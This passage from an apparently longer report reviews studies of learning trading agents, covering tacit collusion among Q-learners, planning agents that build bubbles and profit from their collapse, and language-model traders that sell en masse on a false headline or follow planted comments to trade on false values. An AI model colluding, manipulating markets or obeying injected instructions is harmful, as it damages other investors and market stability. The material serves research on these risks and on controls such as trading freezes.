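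Whether a learner would have stopped in response to the losses depends on how its designer defines the reward. Suppose Knight's trading moved prices steadily by 4 percent in its favour while it built up its positions. Its average trading price would have been 2 percent from the starting price, so after 45 minutes the positions would have shown a paper gain of about 2 percent, or $133 million before trading costs. The loss would have appeared only when Knight tried to close the positions and prices went back. A learner whose reward was the change in the market value of its holdings could therefore have received positive rewards and traded more. An automatic shutdown based on losses could have reacted too late for the same reason.

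A learning agent differs from Knight's program in how its faults can be found and repaired. Knight could have found its fault by retesting Power Peg in 2005, because code that doesn't change will behave the same way after a test as it did during it, under the same conditions. A learner may pass the same test and then change its behaviour as it gains experience. Reinstalling last month's program might not fix the problem either, if the learner keeps the value estimates it has learned since.

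Knight's orders also came from one firm and collected in one account, with a limit that could have stopped them. If 100,000 customers' agents each bought $66,500 of shares, the total would equal Knight's $6.65 billion, but a $2 million limit on each account would block none of the orders.

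## What happens when the other traders are learning too

Knight's router behaved the same way all morning, so a trader who had watched it for a few minutes could have guessed its next order. Learners, by contrast, keep adapting to one another, which undermines the mathematical guarantee for Q-learning because that guarantee relies on averaging. Lucky and unlucky trials eventually cancel out if an action's expected reward stays the same, but when other learners are adapting, the expected reward changes, and an average of old results may not describe the current market.

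Suppose two learners each choose between exchanges A and B every day. A learner that has an exchange to itself earns $2 a day, and two learners on the same exchange earn $0.50 each. They have been sharing A, and each has at some point tried B alone, so both value A at $0.50 and B at $2. Both now move to B. With a learning rate of 0.5, their estimates for B fall to $1.25, $0.88 and $0.69, approaching $0.50 but always staying above it. Neither learner therefore goes back to A, although it is now empty and either could earn $2 there alone. If one of them explored A, both would soon be earning $2. If both explored it on the same day, each would earn $0.50 and its estimate for A would not change.

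Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) point out in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that existing proofs about the long-run behavior of several Q-learners cover only simplified cases, typically with two players and two actions. The proofs also tend to require learning rates that shrink over time, while real programs often keep them constant.

### Small changes in exploration, large changes in behaviour

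Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study a smoothed version of Q-learning that is simple enough to analyse. It has no separate states, and the probability xᵢ of choosing action i changes continuously. Its growth rate is proportional to

(uᵢ − ū) − τ × (ln xᵢ − L)

Here uᵢ is the reward from action i, ū is the learner's average reward, and L is the average of the logarithms of its choice probabilities, weighted by those probabilities. The first part shifts the learner towards actions with above-average rewards. The second shifts it towards actions it rarely chooses, and the temperature τ sets how strongly. The learner's probabilities stop changing when the two parts cancel for every action, which happens when each xᵢ is proportional to exp(uᵢ/τ). This is the temperature rule from the start of the report, except that the rewards now depend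 on the other players' probabilities, which must also stop changing.

Take a game in which two players each choose A or B and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the other player chooses A with probability y, then A pays y on average and B pays 1 − y. A player at rest therefore chooses A with probability

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2y − 1)/τ))

Setting both probabilities to 50 percent always satisfies this condition. Whether the players stay there depends on how strongly each responds when the other moves slightly away from 50 percent. For small moves, each percentage point by one player leads the other to move 0.5/τ points.

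| Temperature τ | Response to a one-point lean | Where the players settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | even mixing |
| 0.5 | 1 point | even mixing |
| 0.45 | 1.1 points | about 76% on one action |
| 0.4 | 1.25 points | about 86% on one action |
| 0.2 | 2.5 points | about 99% on one action |

The response ratio works like the feedback gain g. Above a temperature of 0.5, the ratio is below 1 and any lean towards one action fades. Below 0.5, a chance lean towards either action grows until both players strongly favour that action. At 0.4, there are three resting points (86 percent on A, 86 percent on B and even mixing), but the slightest disturbance moves the players away from even mixing.

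In the matching game, the new resting points move gradually away from even mixing. With unequal payoffs, the change can be abrupt. One of Leonardos and Piliouras's examples is the Stag Hunt, a standard game about risky cooperation. In a market version with the same payoffs, two market makers each post either large or small orders. If both post large orders, each earns 3. If only one does, it earns 0 and the other earns 2. If both post small orders, each earns 1.5. Large orders are the better choice only if the other market maker posts them more than 60 percent of the time.

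Suppose both have learned to post large orders, and both slowly raise their temperature. At 0.36 they still post large orders about 85 percent of the time. At 0.37 that resting point no longer exists, and the share falls to about 2 percent. Lowering the temperature again doesn't bring the large orders back, because small orders remain the best reply to small orders. A temporary increase in exploration has permanently halved their income and removed most of the liquidity they supplied.

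Enough exploration by just one of the players has the same effect, whatever the other one does. But exploration can also help players escape a bad outcome. In another of Leonardos and Piliouras's games, it raises their payoffs from 1 each to 1.5 and 1.8. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that, depending on the game, exploration can multiply or divide the players' rewards by an arbitrarily large factor.

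They also proved that each learner's regret stays bounded if exploration counts as part of the reward. But bounded regret doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because it only compares a learner's results with those of the best single choice against what the others actually did. The market makers stuck with small orders have almost no regret, because each is responding well to the other.

The equations describe average behaviour in a game with fixed payoffs and no prices, so they can't show how likely such a jump is in a real market. But they do show that reducing exploration at the end of a trial may not undo its effects.

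### One learner among rational investors

Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025), in *Trading against Algorithms*, put a single large Q-learner into a market of investors who understand how it learns. The learner can hold anything between one share bought and one share sold short. Its position depends on Q, its estimate of how much better buying is than selling:

position = (1 − exp(−Q/τ)) / (1 + exp(−Q/τ))

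Positive returns raise Q, and Q otherwise drifts back towards zero. When a company pays an unexpectedly high dividend, the price rises and so does the learner's Q. The learner then buys, which raises the price further. The higher price then makes the share less attractive, so later returns are lower and Q falls again.

This loop makes volatility depend on past returns even when the volatility of the news is constant. With τ at 1, the learner buys about 0.24 shares when Q rises from 0 to 0.5, but less than 0.04 when Q rises from 3 to 3.5, because by then it already holds nearly as much as it can. The learner therefore adds most to volatility when it is undecided. The effect also grows with the learner's size and learning rate.

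In Banerjee and Szydlowski's model, the average investor can still gain from the learner's presence when the need to share risk is strong, and the learner makes a profit too. Suppose many investors want to sell the share short to offset a risk elsewhere, such as a business whose income rises and falls with the dividend. Their selling lowers the price, the learner discovers that buying is profitable, and its buying gets the sellers a better price than they would have had without it. Investors who want to buy are worse off, because the learner competes with them. A rule based only on volatility could therefore remove a learner that benefits investors on average.

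The conditions are favourable, however. Investors can work out the learner's Q from past prices, and the model has no margin calls that would force them to sell at a bad moment. The learner also updates its estimates for both buying and selling after every return, whichever it chose, so it doesn't need exploratory orders to learn about the neglected action. A real trader could do this if it were too small to affect prices, but a large one can't observe what the price would have been if it had sold instead of bought.

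### Herds and the traders who ride them

Aldridge's *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) models trading through an automated market maker, a program common in cryptocurrency markets that holds a pool of two assets and sets the price by formula. If the pool holds x tokens and y dollars, the price of a token is y/x dollars, and each trade keeps x times y constant. A purchase that adds 1 percent to the dollars removes about 1 percent of the tokens, so the price rises by about 2 percent.

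Herd-followers buy after a rise and sell after a fall, and arbitrageurs do the opposite. The return in each period is

r = b × D + news

where D is +1 if the previous return was positive and −1 if it was negative. The strength of the feedback, b, is the price impact λ times the difference between the amounts that herd-followers and arbitrageurs trade. It is positive when the herd dominates and negative when arbitrageurs do.

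Suppose the news follows a normal distribution and b equals its standard deviation. After a fall in a herd-dominated market, the next return is negative unless the news is at least one standard deviation better than average. The chance of another fall is therefore 84 percent, and a run of falls lasts 1/(1 − 0.84), or about 6.3 periods, on average. If arbitrageurs dominate to the same degree, the chance is 16 percent and the average run lasts 1.2 periods.

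Yet one-period returns have the same distribution in both markets. The previous return is equally likely to have been up or down, so in both markets the traders push the price up half the time and down half the time. A supervisor who looked only at one-period volatility, the frequency of large losses or trading volume could not tell the two markets apart.

Herding and arbitrage can still be told apart over two periods, because pushes in the same direction add up and opposite pushes cancel. With the numbers above, two-period returns are nearly twice as volatile under herding as under arbitrage. Aldridge proposes counting how often a return has the same sign as the one before. For an error rate of 5 percent, this test needs 27 periods when b is as large as the typical news. If b is a tenth of that, it needs about 2,700 periods, or nearly four months of hourly data in a market that never closes.

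The model then adds learners that can ride with the herd for one period, lean against it, or stay out. A rider's own price impact cancels out between opening and closing the position, so its profit comes only from the herd's later orders. Leaning always loses money, because the trader pays a fee to trade against a trend that the herd will probably extend.

In Aldridge's example, riding carries a fee of 0.2. A lone rider would earn 0.185 before the fee, so riding isn't worthwhile. But riders make trends more persistent, which makes riding more profitable, and if everyone rides, each earns 0.216 before the fee. Riding becomes worthwhile once the share of riders passes about 21 percent. In a simulation that started with 15 percent riders, learning reduced their share to 0.9 percent. When it started with 40 percent, their share rose to 98 percent, and the average run of falls lasted 3.59 periods,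 compared with 2.62 from the herd alone.

The starting shares matter most when learners are new and explore widely. If they begin by trying all three options equally often, riders and leaners cancel each other out at first, but leaners lose the most and give up first. By a rough calculation from Aldridge's equations, this would leave the share of riders well above 21 percent, and the market would tip towards riding. So learners can end up strengthening a herd even when their exploration is unbiased.

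Market makers change the outcome because they receive a spread for taking the other side. They leave when their average loss from trading against the herd exceeds the spread. In Aldridge's example, the herd's trading is 0.3, and riders' capital is measured in the same units. The market makers leave once riders' capital passes 0.51, and the average run of falls then jumps from 3.00 to 3.37 periods. Trends last longer without them, so they do not return until riders' capital drops below 0.21. When Aldridge let both groups learn as riders' capital changed, the market makers left at about 0.6 and returned at about 0.1. A temporary burst of trend-riding could therefore leave a market short of liquidity long after most of the riders had gone.

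Several assumptions limit what the model can show about crashes. The herd reacts to the direction of the last return but not to its size, so a fall of 0.01 percent provokes as much selling as a fall of 10 percent. Runs of falls can become longer, but the falls within them don't grow as they do when g is above 1. The price also isn't tied to prices outside the pool. In real markets, a trader who sees a token for $95 in one place and $100 in another has a good reason to trade against the herd, and this kind of arbitrage is common in cryptocurrency markets.

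Aldridge's comparison with real data gives the theory little support at the hourly scale. A companion study covers three cryptocurrencies, AAVE, ETC and SUI, from March 2024 to February 2026. The variance of two-hour returns was 1.010 to 1.017 times what it would be if successive hours were unrelated, a ratio statistically indistinguishable from 1. Even if the excess were real, b would be only 1 to 2 percent of the typical news. Hours with falls of more than 2 percent clustered slightly, in runs averaging 1.09 to 1.13 hours instead of 1.02 to 1.04. Aldridge attributes this to alternating calm and volatile periods, which the model leaves out.

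The data don't rule out feedback that lasts for minutes, as in the 2010 crash, or that appears only on rare days and disappears in a two-year average. But they give no reason to think that herding usually dominates these markets. The companion study trained its agents separately, on prices that their orders could not move, so it can't test the tipping point either.

### Two learners that hold back

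Dou, Goldstein and Ji study traders who have better information than the rest of the market. Suppose two speculators both know that an asset is worth $1.20 more than others think, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price by 10 cents. In this simplified version of their model, the speculators can compete or hold back:

| | Shares bought by each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 and 400 | $160 and $160 |
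| Both hold back | 300 and 300 | $180 and $180 |
| Only the second holds back | 400 and 300 | $200 and $150 |

Both speculators earn more if both hold back, but each is tempted to buy more. Human traders could secretly agree to hold back, though this would usually be illegal. In theory, speculators can also manage it without an agreement if each watches the price. If it moves more than it should when both hold back, both compete for a while as a punishment. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Dou and colleagues use, one period of punishment costs a cheater $19 in today's terms, slightly less than the $20 gained by cheating. Two periods cost $37, so cheating loses money.

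In the experiments, two Q-learners replaced the speculators. They were not told to cooperate and could not communicate. The market also included noise traders, who buy and sell at random, a group of investors who respond to the price but not to news, and a market maker who learns from past data. Each period brought a new asset. Each learner knew the asset's value and the previous asset's value and price, and chose among 15 order sizes. Its table had 46,500 entries. Exploration was random and faded slowly, giving each order size about 1.3 million random trials. Each set of conditions was run 1,000 times, and a run ended only when neither learner's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

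At every level of noise trading, the learners ended up earning more than they would have under competition but less than a perfect cartel would. Their profits were highest when there was very little noise trading or a great deal of it.

When there was little noise and enough of the investors who ignore news, the learners behaved much as the theory of punishment predicts. Early on, while each learner's rival was still trading at random, large orders paid well, so both learned to place them. This competition then reduced the profits from large orders. Through occasional exploration, the learners found that small orders earned more after a period in which the price had moved only moderately. Once both placed small orders after moderate moves, the price kept moving moderately, so they kept placing small orders. After a large price move, both still found large orders best, and placing them served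 as the punishment, although neither had learned to do so for that purpose.

With a lot of noise, a learner can infer too little about its rival's order from the price for this to work. The learners held back for a different reason, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. If noise traders buy at the same time as a learner, the price rises and the learner may lose heavily. It loses the most on large orders, so a few bad trials can put it off placing them, just as one bad day put the toy trader off the bold strategy. Both learners end up too cautious, and since each benefits from the other's caution, both earn more than they would by competing.

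Even with more than a million random trials, a few bad ones could mislead the learners, because their constant learning rate of 0.01 gave recent results much more weight than old ones. An estimate of this kind is only about as precise as a plain average of the last 200 trials, however many there have been. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues report that under heavy noise profits depend mainly on the learning rate and little on the exploration rate. Correcting this mistake would take a longer memory rather than more exploration.

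Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. The objection is fair for over-pruning, and Dou and colleagues accept that some earlier researchers wouldn't have called it collusion either. Whatever the behavior is called, they found that in both cases prices reflected the asset's value less accurately and the market was less liquid. They measured liquidity by how little the market maker's holdings change when noise traders trade, which doesn't translate directly into the price impact λ or the feedback gain g.

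The price-trigger result relates more directly to exploratory orders. If learners compete after every large price move, an exploratory order big enough to cause such a move would lead all of them to place larger orders in the next period, which is a mild cascade. In the experiments, noise trading occasionally set off such episodes, and the learners later returned to trading with restraint. Exploration had almost stopped by then, so the results don't show how often learners that kept exploring would disrupt that restraint.

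### Learners that plan

The learners in the first study react to the previous period. In their second study, Dou, Goldstein and Ji added a planning module that lets a learner anticipate how its current orders will affect its later opportunities. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that also includes feedback traders, who buy when prices rise, and arbitrageurs who lack the means to correct every mispricing.

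Planning can be profitable in such a market. Suppose every 100 shares bought or sold move the price by one cent, and two learners buy 500 shares each. The price rises by 10 cents, and they pay an average of 5 cents above the starting price. If they sold immediately, they would receive the same average and make nothing. But if they wait, the rise attracts feedback traders, who buy 1,500 shares and raise the price by another 15 cents. The learners then sell their 1,000 shares at an average of 20 cents above the starting price, for a joint profit of $150. The feedback traders paid an average of 17.5 cents above the starting price, and the price is now only 15 cents above it. It may fall further if they also sell when prices drop.

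According to Dou, the learners face two problems. First, once the price is high, each wants to sell before the other. In the example, the first to sell earns $87.50 and the other earns $62.50. Second, if one of them doesn't help push the price up, a bubble may not form, and the other then has little means of punishing it. The simulated learners still solved both problems without communicating, using a more elaborate version of the price trigger. When feedback trading was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and then profited from their collapse. Goldstein's slides describe the end of such an episode as a "crash-like reversal".

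This goes further than discovering momentum ignition by chance, when a random sale turns out to be profitable. A planning learner can value a purchase for the buying it will provoke, even if the purchase itself earns nothing. It also has an incentive to keep g high, because it profits from the feedback traders' response and would have little to exploit in a market with few of them.

### From simulations to real markets

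Goldstein argues that these experiments avoid a familiar weakness of research on people. Human subjects may behave differently in a laboratory than at work, but algorithms "do not know the difference", so the results should be credible for real markets. A Q-learner will indeed learn in the same way in a simulation and on an exchange if it receives the same states and rewards in both. But there are good reasons to doubt that the states and rewards would be the same.

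The learners need a long time to settle. At one trade a second during US trading hours, 20 million periods would take more than three years and 50 billion about 8,500 years. Yang (2025), in discussion slides also titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asks whether traders train their algorithms for that long, whether they have enough observations, and what happens when conditions vary. The simulations kept the amount of noise and the number of informed traders fixed, but on a real exchange both would change many times before the learners had settled.

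Dou and colleagues reply in part that firms already train such programs in simulated markets before using them, because training with real money is slow and expensive. Simulation deals with the problem of training time but creates another for the price-trigger result. The two learners in their study developed the punishment pattern by trading against each other for millions of periods. If rival funds train their programs privately, the programs don't have this shared history. They would first trade against each other on the exchange, each using a strategy it had learned against other opponents.

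The learners in the March 2025 version also used the same algorithm and settings. Dou and colleagues think this helps collusion but is not essential to it, and they point out that many firms may build on similar underlying models. A supplier that trained copies of one program against each other and sold them to competing firms would come much closer to the experiment's conditions. In the March version, Dou and colleagues describe the study as qualitative and a proof of concept, which is a more modest claim than Goldstein's.

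Over-pruning is the result most likely to apply elsewhere. It requires only noisy rewards and a learner that forgets old results, and both are common in practice. Yang lists several other studies in which Q-learners preferred safe choices. In one of them, currency speculators attacked an exchange rate less often than theory predicts, which prevented some crises. Such caution would make a learner less likely to start a large price move, but it could also make the learner slower to buy after a cascade had pushed the price well below the asset's value.

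## Experiments with markets of language-model traders

Agents built on language models can come to behave alike much faster than Q-learners, because they start with whatever their training text contained about crashes, rumours and bargain buying. A Q-learner starts with an empty table and fills it in only through its own trades. Dou and colleagues' Q-learners needed millions of periods of trading against each other before they settled into a common pattern. Two agents that run on the same language model may respond in the same way to the first headline they see, even if they have never traded in the same market.

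A Q-learner changes one estimate slightly after each trade, while a language-model agent can reverse its behaviour as soon as its prompt contains something new, such as a news item or a note about yesterday's loss.

Only one of the experiments below, a study of fund redemptions, involves exploration, and only by its Q-learners. The others measure correlated response, in which many agents do the same thing at about the same time because they have similar training or see the same information.

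### Leaving a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper of the European Central Bank, gave both kinds of agent the same decision. A mutual fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them must choose at the same moment whether to redeem a share for 1 or leave the money in the fund. For every 1 it pays out, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because they are hard to sell quickly. If W other investors redeem, one who stays receives

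2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ (theta), between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 do. When θ is between 0.5 and roughly 0.77, the better choice depends on the other investors, so a fear of redemptions can bring them about.

The Q-learners trained for 500,000 rounds. Each explored about 100,000 times, mostly early on, because the exploration rate declined. By the end, all 30 redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was higher.

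The language-model investors were 30 separate calls to R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with identical prompts and the temperature set to zero. When θ was in the middle range, some redeemed and some stayed. In some calls, R1's written reasoning was based on the assumption that the others would stay. In other calls, the assumption was that they would play safe or were equally likely to do either. Copies of one model can act differently when a problem has several defensible answers, because tiny numerical differences between calls can decide which answer a copy reaches.

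Anand and colleagues then added a risk of default. Investors who stayed received a higher payment with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payment unchanged. R1 compared the averages and behaved much as before. The Q-learners redeemed even when θ was as high as about 0.85, where staying paid more on average whatever the others did.

The learners went wrong because chance defaults lowered their estimates of staying too far. With θ at 0.8, staying is worth 1.60 on average if nobody redeems. The learning rate was 0.1, so each default cut the estimate for staying by a tenth. Five defaults in a row would take it from 1.60 to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of this is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so a long training run will probably include some such streaks. If one happens after exploration has faded, the learner is stuck with the low estimate. Anand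 and colleagues call this the hot stove effect. The toy trader made the same mistake by giving up the bold strategy after one bad day, but here the mistake can also spread. Once the other 29 learners have redeemed, staying is worth only about 1.05 on average, and a single default can take the last learner's estimate below 1.

These learners explored too little. If they had continued to stay occasionally, their estimates would have come closer to the average payoff, but Anand and colleagues consider this unrealistic because exploration costs money. A lower learning rate only delayed the problem. Making losses smaller helped more. When a default left investors with 0.75 instead of nothing, and the average payoff stayed the same, the learners no longer redeemed in cases where staying was always better.

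The evidence on R1 is narrower because it made each decision once, with no memory, so it neither learned nor explored. It also redeemed less often when the prompt didn't mention a fund. The copies reasoned more alike when each received a slightly different estimate of θ. They consistently assumed that the others would redeem below some cut-off, and redemptions closely matched the theory.

### Following a signal or following the crowd

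If agents copied each other's trades, one exploratory order could set off a chain of imitators. Hansen and Lee (2025) found little copying in their Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, using four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon instead of people.

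The asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. Before seeing its signal, the trader states what it would do if the signal were good and if it were bad. A trader herds if it would follow the majority of earlier trades in both cases. In one version of the experiment, the market maker sets prices as if the traders probably had no information, so it moves the price too little. After a run of purchases, buying can then be profitable even with a bad signal.

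| Share of decisions in that version | Professionals | Language models | Models told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the signal, good or bad | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Herded | about 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Refused to trade, whatever the signal | 17% | 0% | 0% |

The professionals herded so rarely that the models had little room to improve on them. Hansen and Lee (2026) estimate their herding rate at 6 percent in an updated version of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. People differed from the models mainly in other ways, such as refusing to trade.

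The models avoided herding because they overlooked the evidence in earlier trades. In one round, the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Using only the signal's accuracy, Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, so buying was the better choice after either signal.

According to the 2025 abstract, agents can herd when "explicitly guided to make profit-maximizing decisions". But telling a model to act as a profit-maximising professional trader made little difference. The models herded when they were told in which rounds herding was optimal, which no real trader could know for certain.

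Hansen and Lee also tested how associations from training affect models' decisions. When a red signal meant good news and a green one bad news, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 was unaffected. A thousand agents running on Claude 3.5 would all have made the same mistake without copying one another.

In the 2026 version, Hansen and Lee used the measured decisions to simulate longer markets. Prices reached the asset's value sooner with language models than with people alone, even when half of the traders were people. Prices usually reached it even sooner with models that herded at the right times, but in a few of those markets they ended up far from it after misleading early signals. After 100 periods, the price was within 0.13 of the asset's value in three quarters of the markets with these models, but it was off by 99.99 in the worst one.

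These traders had no earlier losses to react to, and each had its own signal. If every agent reads the same false report and sells, none is herding in Hansen and Lee's sense, because each follows its own information. The result therefore does not rule out a crash that starts with shared news.

### Capable models and shared errors

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that score higher on general benchmarks also trade more alike. Seven models chose trades in 64 scenarios that varied in price, trend, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, the researchers subtracted the part of its trades that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its value, then compared the remainders for every pair of models. The more capable the two models were, the more similar their remainders were. Whether both models came from the same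 company made no significant difference.

Like correlated exploratory orders, similar remainders don't cancel out in a large group. If σ² is the variance of one model's remainder and ρ the average correlation between two models, the variance of the average over N models is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models reduces only the part of the variance that is divided by N, the number of models. In the experiment, the variance of a single model (σ²) was 0.021 and the covariance between models (ρσ²) was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. The average of ten models therefore has a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if the models were independent, and this variance never falls below 0.010 however many models take part.

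The link with capability is less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they aren't independent. The remainders also include sensible responses to trends and analysts' views, and part of the similarity may come from good models finding the same good answer.

Ross and colleagues simulated markets where copies of one language model traded alongside noise traders. The asset's value started at $100, jumped to $120 and later fell to $90. When the agents received a roughly accurate signal of the value, prices followed it more closely as more agents joined. With no noise traders left, prices differed from the value by an average of between $1.33 and $2.10. The error was largest with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, because it traded most cautiously. Hansen and Lee cite a similar result by Henning and colleagues, whose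 language-model traders priced an asset close to its value when they knew its expected dividends.

False information reversed the effect, and more agents meant larger price errors because they all made the same mistake. In each round, every agent received eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In markets made up entirely of agents, price errors were five to seven times as large as in a market with only noise traders.

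The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the test partly measured how readily models follow instructions in their prompts. Every market contained copies of a single model, which tend to respond alike whatever their capability. The claim that more capable models make markets riskier is an inference from both the comparison of pairs and the market results. No experiment tested this claim directly, and the false-information experiment, with three models and three runs per condition, was too small to settle it.

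### One false headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena trace the path from one model's decision to a crash in much more detail. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 108 market situations, three times each. Each prompt contained a stock's recent prices and a position of 300 shares, either just bought or down 3 percent, and the model had to choose once whether to buy, sell or hold. Half of the prompts also contained a false, unsourced report of bad news about the company.

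DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the false report, and Luna sold in 77 percent of cases. All three nearly always sold their whole position. They differed more in how they responded to prices alone. Luna never traded without news. DeepSeek sold in 89 percent of cases when the price had just dropped by 6 percent and its position was already losing money. After a fall, Gemini often bought if it had only just bought the shares, but sometimes sold if its position was already losing money.

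Wang and Saxena used these percentages to build simulated agents. Every four minutes, at staggered times, each agent buys, sells or holds with the probabilities measured for its current situation. TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, took about that long to reach a decision in Wang and Saxena's tests. The other participants are value traders, who know that the share is worth $100 and buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that. A sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents in calm conditions and by up to five times as much when prices swing sharply.

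In this market, the speed of selling largely determines how far the price falls. If someone sells 200 shares a second, the price settles $2.50 below its starting level, where value traders buy 200 a second. A simulated sale at this pace, of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, lowered the price by 2.6 percent. A sale of 220,000 shares in five minutes, modelled on the 2010 crash, lowered it by 9.2 percent.

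Four hundred agents held 120,000 shares between them and sold most of these within about four minutes of the false headline. The price fell by about 9.6 percent on average, and in every run it fell by at least 5 percent, Wang and Saxena's threshold for a flash crash. The price recovered within minutes as the value traders bought. The headline caused a crash in 92 percent of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 2 percent of runs with 100.

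The agents could also worsen a crash without any false news. In the 2010-style crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2 to 17.3 percent because they sold as their losses grew. A constant feedback gain of 0.47 would have the same effect. Gemini agents deepened the fall only to 10.8 percent, and Luna agents did not deepen it at all. DeepSeek agents that decided faster, once every minute, deepened it to 35.9 percent.

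### Why the US pause did not start

Wang and Saxena added a version of Limit Up-Limit Down, the rule US exchanges use to pause trading in single stocks. In their version, trading pauses if the price stays for 15 seconds at a limit 5 percent away from its average over the previous five minutes. The pause didn't start in any of 300 runs with the false headline and 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrive over four minutes, so the average follows the price down.

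Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. Its average over the last five minutes is then $96.80, and the lower limit, 5 percent below that average, is $91.96, which the price still hasn't reached. If the limit had stayed at $95, the price would have reached it after two and a half minutes.

In the 2010-style crash, the rule paused trading about twice per run. The agents' orders remained pending during the pauses, and the price still fell by 12.9 percent.

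### Halts and limits outside the model

Three other controls acted on the agents. An order freeze stopped new orders for ten minutes after the price fell by more than three times its normal one-minute variation. Position and loss limits capped each agent at 300 shares and barred it from trading once it had lost 3 percent. A second-source rule kept agents from acting on news until another source confirmed it. The freeze and the limits used prices and positions that a broker can observe, so they did not have to wait for a language model. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

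| Control | False headline | Sale over ten minutes | 2010-style crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| US single-stock pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second-source rule | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and limits together | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

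The freeze worked in all three cases because it took effect at the first sharp fall and blocked the orders that would have followed. The limits were less effective after the headline, since many agents sold before they had lost any money. The second-source rule did not stop agents from selling in response to falling prices.

An agent that reached its loss limit of 3 percent stopped trading and kept its shares. When Wang and Saxena made agents sell at that limit instead, as a stop-loss order would, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs because the sales triggered one another. A loss limit that looks sensible for one investor can therefore crash the price when hundreds of agents share it.

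The freeze also caused false halts. In an hour without any shock, it stopped trading among 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and among 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because the agents' own trades moved the price enough to trigger it. Agents that explored would presumably trigger it more often. A less sensitive threshold reduced the number of false halts and still prevented most of the damage.

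### How much depends on the design

The threshold of a few hundred agents depends heavily on timing and order size. When agents' decision intervals varied between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in 13 percent of runs, and 600 did so in 97 percent. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents never caused a crash, but 400 still caused one every time. Real agents run on different schedules and hold different positions, so the 400-agent threshold doesn't apply to a real stock.

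It takes more agents to crash a deeper market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena compare that number to about 1 percent of Robinhood's agentic accounts. The comparison assumes that each of those accounts holds $30,000 of the same stock, or $45 million in total, and acts on the same model's decisions.

The choice of model mattered most when agents responded to prices, as the differences between DeepSeek and Luna show, but it also mattered for some news. When shown two real hoaxes, from 2013 and 2023, Luna nearly always held its shares and usually replied that the report needed confirmation. Gemini recognised one of the hoaxes from its training data, so tests with famous events can make a model look more careful than it is. A market with all three models still crashed in every headline run with 400 agents, but the 2010-style crash deepened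 only to 12.8 percent.

Changing the prompt had mixed effects. Giving the agents five different investor profiles, from long-term saver to day trader, reduced headline crashes from about 92 percent of runs to 4 percent with 200 DeepSeek agents, but with 400 agents the market crashed in every run. The profiles also made some Luna agents follow trends, and these agents deepened the 2010-style crash, which Luna agents with the ordinary prompt had not done. All these prompts described one stock and very little else. An agent that manages a varied portfolio and can look up more information might not sell everything because of one report.

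The simulation has no human traders who might doubt the headline, panic or step in to buy. The value traders represent all other buyers. They always know the right price and never run out of money, which probably makes prices recover too easily. But a real stock might attract more buyers as it falls. With twice as many value traders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, though 400 still did. Leaving out human traders could therefore make the simulated crashes either too severe or too mild.

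A further check replaced the fixed probabilities with a separate call to Luna for each agent's decision during the ten minutes after the headline, using prices that the agents' own sales had moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as with the fixed probabilities. This supports the measured responses, but the agents still didn't learn from their losses or try anything new.

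One exploratory order would have little effect in this market. A 300-share sale lowers the price by 12 cents when the market is calm, and the value traders would undo half of that in about 20 seconds. But a sale moves the price by the same amount whatever the reason for it, so if 400 agents each explored by selling 300 shares, spread over the same ten minutes, they would match the 120,000-share sale in the simulation. That sale caused a flash crash in 94 percent of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents also in the market. A shared software update could make many agents explore at once, but none of these experiments included one.

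## Circuit breakers: how they work and what they have done

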